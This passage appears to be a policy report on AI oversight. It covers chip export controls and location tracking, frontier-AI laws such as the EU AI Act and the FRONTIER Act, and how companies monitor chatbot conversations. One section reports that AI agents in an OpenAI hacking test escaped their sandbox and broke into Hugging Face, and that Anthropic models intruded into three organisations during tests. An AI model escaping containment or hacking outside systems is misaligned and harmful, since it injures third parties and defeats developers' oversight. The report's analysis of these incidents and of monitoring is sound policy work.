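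The most prominent case is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. Then Nvidia's lawyers contacted Commerce, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Nvidia's general counsel stopped the sales after some inspections of shipments were blocked. Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, on 23 November 2026, 17 months after its main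 supplier stopped selling to it. Megaspeed says it obeys the export laws, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate in December that his company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The criminal investigation continues.

If the Megaspeed allegations are true, a location check might have shown when the chips left, and that would have been valuable evidence. But it wouldn't have made anybody act sooner, since Commerce and Nvidia were suspicious long before Commerce acted. People who cite Megaspeed as the reason to track every chip should also explain why officials took so long when they had a named suspect.

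### From checking buyers to tracking chips

Grunewald told Transformer that a typical smuggler uses a shell company in a third country such as Malaysia. The company imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. BIS has so few resources that policing this by following the paperwork is close to impossible. In May 2025 members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to be able to show where their chips are.

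Its drafters have left a good deal of choice about how. A marked-up draft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered exports. That could mean any of the following:

- regular audits or stock counts at the approved site;
- regular certificates from an American-based company that keeps secure control of the chips;
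- location checks by signal delay;
- another method that gives Commerce significant confidence about location.

Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip.

The draft also has limits that matter for privacy, and legislators made the bill narrower as they revised it. It doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a location device built into the hardware, or "geofencing", which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also excludes chips not marketed for AI data centres. Without that exclusion, the bill could have reached some home computers, since Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, is powerful enough to need an export licence for China. The edits also seem to delete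 two methods from the list Commerce would study: verifying what work a chip is doing and disabling stolen chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that America needed confidence that exported chips don't end up with the Chinese military. In November, Huang admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly regard as a Chinese asset. He says he doesn't believe she was a spy, and Beijing calls the allegations unfounded. The scandal made opposing the bill much harder, though it provided no new evidence about whether tracking works.

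In early December Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. He was the last person whose agreement was needed. The final wording wasn't public at the time, but Eastland's sources said the changes were minimal. She describes a requirement for either location tracking or stock monitoring, so an exporter might still be able to comply by counting stock without tracking its location.

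### From tracking chips to checking customers

Location checks can't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, because the chips are where they are licensed to be. To prevent this, a regulator has to know who is using the chips.

BIS took that step with a rule that came into force on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or an embargoed country. BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 16,000 units, so the limit is equivalent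 to about 750 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 16,000).

That is a low limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a Biden-era rule, which BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. At the speed chips achieve in practice, 750 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, less than a fortieth of 10^26. But renting that many would cost $36,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour, so a student would not reach the limit by accident.

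The rule also makes companies check on each other. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects an exporter to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. A data centre whose chips are already installed also needs BIS's permission if it starts serving restricted companies above the limit. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

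Katten points out that the rule also covers work done for the direct customer's own clients, such as when a company in Singapore rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese client. An operator therefore has to ask what a large customer is doing and for whom. Computing used only to recommend products or content, as online shops do, is exempt, but only if the supplier sends BIS details of the customer.

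The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks diversion is more likely there. American-owned recipients are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on the parties, products and quantities. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will also have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

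It isn't clear that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that export rules didn't cover providing computing power, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed the extra powers. The House has passed the bill, but it hadn't become law when BIS issued the rule in mid-November. Congress may instead settle the matter through the AI Overwatch Act, which includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies and which legislators plan to attach to the same defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would also block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

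A company could still get round the limit by splitting a job between providers. Renting 700 H100s from each of five unconnected data centres would give it 3,500, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If it networked the centres into one system, they would probably count as "linked data centers" and together exceed the limit, but each operator would see only its own part.

### The four questions

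The Commerce Department had already proposed a much broader rule in January 2024, which it seems never to have finalized. American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyber-attacks. The identity checks had no minimum size, so they would have covered someone in Kenya who rented a small server for a blog. Companies would also have had to ask Americans for information to work out which customers were foreign.

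| | Chip Security Act (July 2025 draft) | Data-centre rule (November 2026) | Cloud proposal (January 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is watched? | Companies abroad that hold AI data-centre chips | Overseas data centres and their customers, mainly large ones | Every foreign customer, including individuals |
| What does the watcher collect? | Location, current user, signs of tampering | Owners, amount of computing, some information about its purpose | Names, addresses, payment and contact details, internet addresses; reports on some training runs |
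| Does it go on always? | Yes, at intervals | Checks before sales and when use changes; monthly reports on some exports | Yes, from the opening of an account |
| Who holds the information? | Commerce and exporters | Exporters and data centres, with some reports to BIS | Cloud companies, with some reports to Commerce |

None of the three involves reading what people write, so they are far less intrusive than monitoring inference. The Remote Access Security Act doesn't fit in the table because it would give BIS powers without specifying what to collect. Its effect on privacy would depend on the rules BIS wrote.

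The safeguards are weakest on the fourth question. The Chip Security Act draft lets Commerce verify the ownership and location of chips in whatever manner it finds appropriate. The draft doesn't mention a court order or a date for deleting the records, though it tells Commerce to prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity if the department later requires stronger mechanisms. A company can probably accept this wording, but it would be worrying in a law about people.

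### Objections to tracking, and Nvidia's change of position

Chip companies had three main complaints about tracking: software that reports a chip's location gives attackers another target, honest exporters pay for checks aimed at smugglers, and foreign customers may suspect that the chip can do other things for the American government.

The last fear has already had consequences. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained back doors, citing American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and its security chief compared kill switches and back doors to the encryption chip that the American government promoted in the 1990s. Beijing also wanted to steer buyers towards Chinese chips, so its alarm may not have been sincere, but an Indian or Brazilian buyer could sincerely have the same doubts. The Business Times' *Nvidia's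 scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives its rival Huawei a protected home market. If Huawei's chips become good enough, buyers elsewhere will be able to buy them to avoid American tracking.

An exporter that only has to prove which country a chip is in doesn't need to report the chip's exact address or track it minute by minute. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and 1 per cent of them are out of order on the day of a monthly check. About 100 won't respond. If a smuggler has taken the whole shipment, none will respond, so even slow and imprecise checks can reveal the diversion. These checks are less likely to catch someone who steals a dozen chips, but a dozen chips aren't much use for training a frontier model.

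Supporters also argue that tracking could allow more trade. The draft says tracking may permit more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments. The November rule contains a small version of this bargain, exempting American-owned companies in the five extra countries from licensing if they file monthly reports. Locally owned companies there can reasonably complain that they don't get the same offer.

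Nvidia has largely answered the feasibility objection itself. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could certainly do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Infobae also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, found in September that signal checks are the cheapest option.

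By then Nvidia already had suitable software, Fleet Intelligence, which it had introduced in December 2025 for customers who wanted to monitor their chips' performance. Nvidia had confirmed that it could show which country the chips were in. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, the company said it would require the software at some overseas "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI. The software will verify which chips they have and where, so that Commerce can audit them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that Nvidia will visit customers' sites after delivery, and that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is under 1 per cent of the world's stock.

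Huang's account changed too. In November 2025 he said Nvidia had found no diversion to China. At the hearing he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The new requirement shows that tracking is practical for willing customers, but it hasn't yet shown that tracking catches smugglers. Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for neoclouds that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A supplier under political pressure also has reasons to announce something quickly. Nvidia or BIS could test whether tracking catches smugglers by publishing how many chips stopped reporting in a year, how many of those chips inspectors then found, and where.

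### Inspectors, rewards and audits

Governments could also enforce the existing rule better with less tracking, most simply by hiring more inspectors. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's highest estimate for a worldwide network of location servers was $12.5 million a year. If an inspector costs $250,000 a year including travel, the same money would pay for 50. If each visited two sites a week for 40 weeks, they would make 4,000 visits a year. Some host governments would refuse to let them in, but inspectors can question staff and follow up suspicious invoices, which location servers can't do.

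An inspector can audit a data centre in person by checking a random sample of its chips. If 1,000 of 10,000 chips are missing, a check of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one gone (1 − 0.9^30). If prosecutors are right about the dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment, reading the labels isn't enough. The inspector could instead check each of the 30 chips by attestation, which a fake would fail, and the chips wouldn't have to report anything between visits.

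Rewards for whistleblowers would require even less routine data collection. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2025, would pay people who report violations between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines. The maximum civil fine is generally twice the value of the transaction, so a tip about a $100 million shipment could earn between $20 million and $60 million. But the government has to collect the fine first, and a shell company that has disappeared won't pay it. Rewards should therefore work best against established manufacturers and distributors, which have money and employees who see the paperwork. The bill isn't among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defence bill.

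These methods suit the known cases well, because smuggling thousands of servers takes many people and leaves many traces. But they depend on someone noticing. Location checks cover shipments that nobody has noticed, so it probably makes sense to run occasional, imprecise checks on large shipments and employ enough inspectors to investigate the failures. Spending on tracking alone would give more suspects, but no more inspectors, to an agency that took 17 months longer than Nvidia to act on Megaspeed.

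### How close the rules come to individuals

These controls apply almost entirely to companies, which have no personal privacy to lose. The people who appear in the records are mostly owners and directors, plus employees who deal with exporters. They may lose some privacy, and a firm with Chinese owners will have to answer questions that its competitors don't. But four years of chip controls haven't led BIS to search homes or read private messages.

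Enforcing the controls has still come to require more information about people, because each workaround meant officials had to know something different. They first needed to know who was buying the chips, then where the chips were, then who was renting them and on whose behalf. The rules may also extend from exporting chips to using them. Foster plans to propose next year that advanced processors need a licence to operate, with each one verifying its licence before it connects.

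Individuals are safe from the November rule mainly because it has a 750-chip threshold and applies only to companies, but neither protection is permanent. If algorithms improve and smaller clusters become worth denying to China, BIS will have a reason to lower the threshold, and each reduction will bring in smaller customers. The result could resemble the January 2024 proposal, which also began with a concern about foreign attackers and large AI models. Because that proposal had no minimum size, it would have required a passport or similar identification from a foreigner who wanted to store a few family photographs on a rented server.

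## How rules aimed at large AI developers have worked

Lawmakers can avoid putting duties on small customers by putting them on the companies that build the strongest AI models. These companies are few and easy to find, and they already have most of the information a regulator wants. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind, and Congress is considering one. The laws are new, but the approach faced a hard test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing them.

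### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act places basic duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The laws in the three American states all call for published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Illinois also requires independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls its main distinguishing feature. The last column of the table shows the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, as two House members introduced it in July 2026. Its details come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of those two members.

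| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53), New York (RAISE Act), Illinois (SB 315) | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; in California and New York, the heaviest duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; audits from $1 billion in AI spending over three years, constant outside assessment from $10 billion (both tiers also have a revenue test) |
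| What must they disclose? | Technical documents and a summary of training data; for systemic risk, also risk assessments and serious incidents | Safety plans, reports on new models, serious incidents (within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York) | The same kinds of document, plus edited audit reports |
| Who checks? | The European Commission's AI Office | State officials; in Illinois also independent auditors, every year from 2028 | Private auditors, licensed verifiers, the Commerce Department, state attorneys general who opt in |
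| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

The fines differ widely. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, a fine of 3 per cent is $600 million. California's $1 million fine equals 26 minutes of that revenue, so unless officials find many violations, the embarrassment hurts the company more than the fine. Under the federal bill, one violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

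California's law and the federal bill deal only with catastrophes. The bill defines a catastrophe roughly as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon, committed a serious crime without human supervision, or escaped control. If a model helped 10,000 fraudsters steal $5,000 each, the losses would total only $50 million across 10,000 incidents, so ordinary criminal law would have to deal with them.

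### The federal bill's uncertain future

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill went to two House committees and had not become law by the start of December. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not released the full text.

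The biggest change is that the new version would override only weaker state laws. The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the summary listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

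The bill dies if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump could veto a new version. He prefers what he calls "self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and in September he signed a voluntary accord on safety audits with the heads of six companies. His staff have also opposed a Republican's bill in Utah, HB 286, which used the same 10^26 threshold. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

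Technology companies want one national rule. Their trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government $600 billion better off through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and CCIA assumes the faster adoption rather than demonstrating it. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general (131 passed in 2025 alone), so it is a poor measure of the cost of three laws about frontier developers.

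### Getting information without watching the public

All these laws require the developer to collect the information and someone else to check it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would describe in a safety framework which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release, how it tests for them and how it guards the weights. An auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed the framework.

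A company could pass that audit by promising very little, so the bill directs the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks. It also requires the very largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would judge whether their safeguards were good enough and could see unedited records at any time. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

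The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats a model as good enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Nobody can measure either with much confidence, so two honest verifiers could disagree about the same model.

Employees can reveal what their company leaves out. California protects staff who work on serious risks if they report a danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has no such protection. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online critique, says more precisely that employees could use the bill's confidential incident-reporting channel, which is open to the public, but "they just can't keep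 their job afterward". An earlier draft by the same two sponsors protected these employees, so the omission would be easy to fix.

The answers to the four questions are fairly reassuring. Regulators monitor companies under these laws, a few dozen at most in the upper tiers. They mainly receive documents, test results and incident reports, though under the EU Act the AI Office can also test a model itself if the documents are insufficient. Companies file some reports regularly and others after an incident, but the verifiers would have permanent access. Civil officials hold the information.

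Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of the AI Act, says it requires developers of very capable models to monitor them after release. The regulator can enforce this duty without reading anyone's messages, but developers may want to read them to fulfil it.

### What regulators have asked for so far

The Commission gained its powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Commission asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a proper summary of their training data or joined informal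 talks with the AI Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also received requests.

The leading developers replied, and the AI Office was still analysing their answers in November. Virkkunen said that month that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow. So the EU had obtained documents within months but hadn't yet shown that it would punish a company that broke the rules.

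California's law has been in force since January 2026. Its first public test came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's published framework with the release of its GPT-5.3-Codex model and alleged that the company had skipped a promised safeguard. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied. The group could make the comparison only because the framework was public. Incident reports are harder for outsiders to judge because the state keeps them confidential, and its first annual summary, which will be anonymized, isn't due until 2027.

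New York's law starts in January 2027 and Illinois' audits a year later, so neither has a record yet.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The research group METR found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

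Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to announce the break-in, on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day, eight days after the attack ended. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that those tests went back to April, so the delay in disclosing some of the break-ins was probably much longer.

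A legal deadline wouldn't have made OpenAI report the incident faster, because the slow part was noticing it. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, which would have given OpenAI until 4 August, and OpenAI beat that by two weeks.

It is also doubtful that the attack was reportable in California. The state's law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count even if no one is injured, unless it happens during a test designed to provoke it. The FRONTIER Act clearly improves on this by listing "loss of control" without such conditions.

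Another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, might not cover the attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, and its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to other parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began during a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released.

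Lawyers are having a similar argument in Europe. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some contest whether the AI Act covers these incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some experts say the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is a sensible reading of the law's purpose, but a court might find that it stretches the wording, so a short amendment would be safer than leaving the question to a long lawsuit.

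The Commission was slower than the companies. The AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews. But the office sent its specific questions about the incidents only on 6 November, almost four months after the attack, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe.

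Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had filed incident reports. But the reports didn't give her office an overview, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. If she is right, stricter reporting rules would help only a little, because companies can't report incidents they don't know about.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

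In 2026 the American government used export controls, rather than a law written for the purpose, to temporarily suspend Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a frontier model.

An export restriction on an online AI model can work as a ban, even though export law is narrow on paper. The law concerns what leaves the country, though it can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Officials can block foreign sales of chips without affecting American buyers. But an online model serves all its users through the same website, so a developer that can't reliably tell foreigners from Americans may have to switch it off for everyone.

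Export controls on a model give its developer a strong reason to check every user's identity, even if no official ever asks for it. Identity checks are the obvious way to avoid violating the controls. In this case, a targeted rule could lead to more surveillance of the public than a law that openly regulated the developer.

Two proposals would replace improvised suspensions with a fixed procedure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order would last 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

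Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill that Anthropic drafted. Under it, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before stopping a model, and no other agency could suspend one. This would give developers more protection against a mistaken or vindictive order, which Anthropic has an obvious interest in. It would also be slower, which matters if a model is already outside its developer's control.

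Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's proposal would necessarily have prevented the Fable suspension. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", so they might still be able to use export controls on other grounds. Anthropic's wording looks tighter. Congress would also have to reconcile either proposal with the AI Kill Switch Act, which gives a similar power to a different department.

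### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act requires the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of better algorithms, but allows the official only to raise them. Officials can therefore respond when cheaper hardware brings harmless models above the threshold, but not when better algorithms bring dangerous ones below it. Suppose again that algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations when the law passes would take about 1.1 × 10^25 at a review two years later. A new company could then build a model with that ability and have no obligations under the Act.

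This design still has some merit. If Congress alone can lower the threshold, its members would have to vote in public before the bill covered university departments and hobbyists. The bill would also keep covering the newest abilities, which will probably need the most computing, but not older ones that stay dangerous as they come to need less computing, such as help with a pathogen.

The EU's rules are more flexible. The Commission can raise or lower its threshold, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of what the model can do. This helps the rules fit the danger better, but developers can't be as sure in advance whether the extra duties will apply to them.

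### Auditors and the companies that pay them

A developer chooses and pays its auditor and supplies most of the evidence. The FRONTIER Act bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, apart from payment for the audit. Licensed verifiers face tougher rules. They must disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether they remain independent.

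They can also lose their licence if a model they approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards. They keep it if they identified the problem and recommended a remedy that would have worked, but the developer ignored them. This gives them a good reason to report problems in writing. It may also encourage them to write down every conceivable worry, which would make the important ones harder to find.

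Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the need for such records, because an auditor who arrives in December can reconstruct what 1,200 agents did in July only if somebody kept the logs.

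Good logs can let an auditor confirm that a company ran its tests, but they may not show whether the model behaved differently because it was being tested. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

### Small developers, foreign developers and published weights

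Training a model above 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which costs $138 million at $2 an hour. A company could train several such models, spend $900 million on AI over three years and still avoid the FRONTIER Act's audits, though it would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose critical incidents. A company that spent enough to require audits couldn't avoid them by dividing itself into subsidiaries, because the bill adds their spending together.

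The rules formally apply to foreign developers. The federal bill covers any company in "interstate or foreign commerce", and the EU has already sent questions to Chinese firms. Collecting a fine is harder. A company with European customers or offices has something to lose if it doesn't pay, but one that only posts a file on the internet may not.

An emergency order can't recall copies of an open-weight model after its release, so the right time to act is before or at release. Arab48 notes that an open licence doesn't exempt a developer from the EU's duties if the model poses systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing a model's weights as a substantial change if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the developer would have to publish a report by the time of release. Plan A would prevent the recall problem by banning new open-weight models, but none of these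 laws includes such a ban.

It is also hard for the rules to cover a person who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies another company's model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^25, or nearly a million chip-days on H100s. Removing safeguards takes far less. Lowering the threshold would mostly burden thousands of harmless businesses that adapt open models for their own use, and a criminal wouldn't register anyway.

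### What more monitoring would add

Monitoring compute would be most useful for detecting a large training run that a developer is hiding. If a cloud company's billing records suggested such a run, the regulator could ask why the developer hadn't reported it. Monitoring would do little about small models trained on a few dozen chips, and nothing about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

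A workload classifier would not have caught the Hugging Face attack. The agents were running on computers where everyone expected agents to run, so the classifier would have correctly labeled the work as inference and raised no alarm. Identity checks on OpenAI's customers would not have helped either, because no customer was involved.

Closer monitoring of the agents themselves might have helped. OpenAI could have recorded every connection the test machines made to the outside world and had a person or another program stop the test at the first unexpected one. A law could require large developers to do this and to give auditors the logs. The monitoring would be continuous and detailed, but during a test it would mostly record the developer's own machines. After release, the agents work for customers, so logs of the agents' actions would also show what customers asked them to do.

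## Watching how people use AI models, and what they write

Companies that run AI models on their own servers can record what customers ask for, and the largest ones do. They store conversations, use software to search them for misuse, and employ people to read what the software flags. This is surveillance-based enforcement, although private firms carry it out, because it doesn't require users to be under suspicion. It is the closest existing practice to the Universal Log, the hypothetical scheme in which a ministry gets a copy of every chatbot message. The main difference is that most messages stay with the company.

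### What happens to a conversation

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors ChatGPT. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and other tools scan what users write and how they behave. When the software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding messages. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In an earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, the company said it wasn't telling the police about users who talked about harming themselves, because ChatGPT conversations are so private.

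The companies keep conversations for different lengths of time. These are the consumer terms they published in 2025.

| | Ordinary chats | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if the law or security requires it |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; up to 2 years after a flag for breaking the rules, and up to 7 years for the classifier's scores |
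| Google (Gemini) | 18 months, unless the user picks another period | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen, detached from the account |

If a classifier flags a novelist's murder scene, Anthropic's terms allow the company to keep the chat for two years, even if the novelist deletes it. A false alarm therefore reduces the user's privacy even if nobody bans the account or calls the police.

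Governments ask for little of this material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests for user data from January to June 2026, of which 146 were for the content of conversations. In the previous half-year, OpenAI received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. The company discloses far more without a government request. In the first half of 2026 it made 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for suspected child abuse material, about 160 for every government request. American law requires companies to report such material once they know of it, but not to search for it. Limits on what officials may demand would therefore affect only a small part of what the company discloses.

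### Counting uses without reading chats

A company can also study how people use its model without having staff read their conversations. In December 2024, Anthropic's researchers described a system called Clio that does this.

1. Claude reads each conversation and writes a short summary of what the user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. A second program turns each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and groups the summaries that lie close together.
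3. Clio discards any group that contains too few different users or conversations.
4. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any that might still identify someone.
6. Clio arranges the groups from broad to specific, and analysts browse the result.

The researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. They also used it to check their misuse classifiers and found that these had wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat and job seekers uploading their CVs. Clio also found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, which was hard to spot from single conversations. Anthropic removed those accounts, so the company can evidently trace results back to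 users when it chooses to.

Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on which jobs people use Claude for. OpenAI published a similar study of ChatGPT in September 2025, in which software sorted the messages and no researcher read them. But Clio's privacy isn't guaranteed, because it depends on a model following its instructions. In 2025, Google researchers presented Urania, a system which guarantees that the published results would be almost the same whether or not any one conversation was in the data. It does this by adding random noise, which removes some detail from the results.

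A regulator could ask for reports of this kind. The reports could show, for example, that questions about growing viruses had doubled in a year, without exposing anyone who asked them. They couldn't identify a lone attacker, because Clio discards any group of one in its third step.

### What the companies have caught

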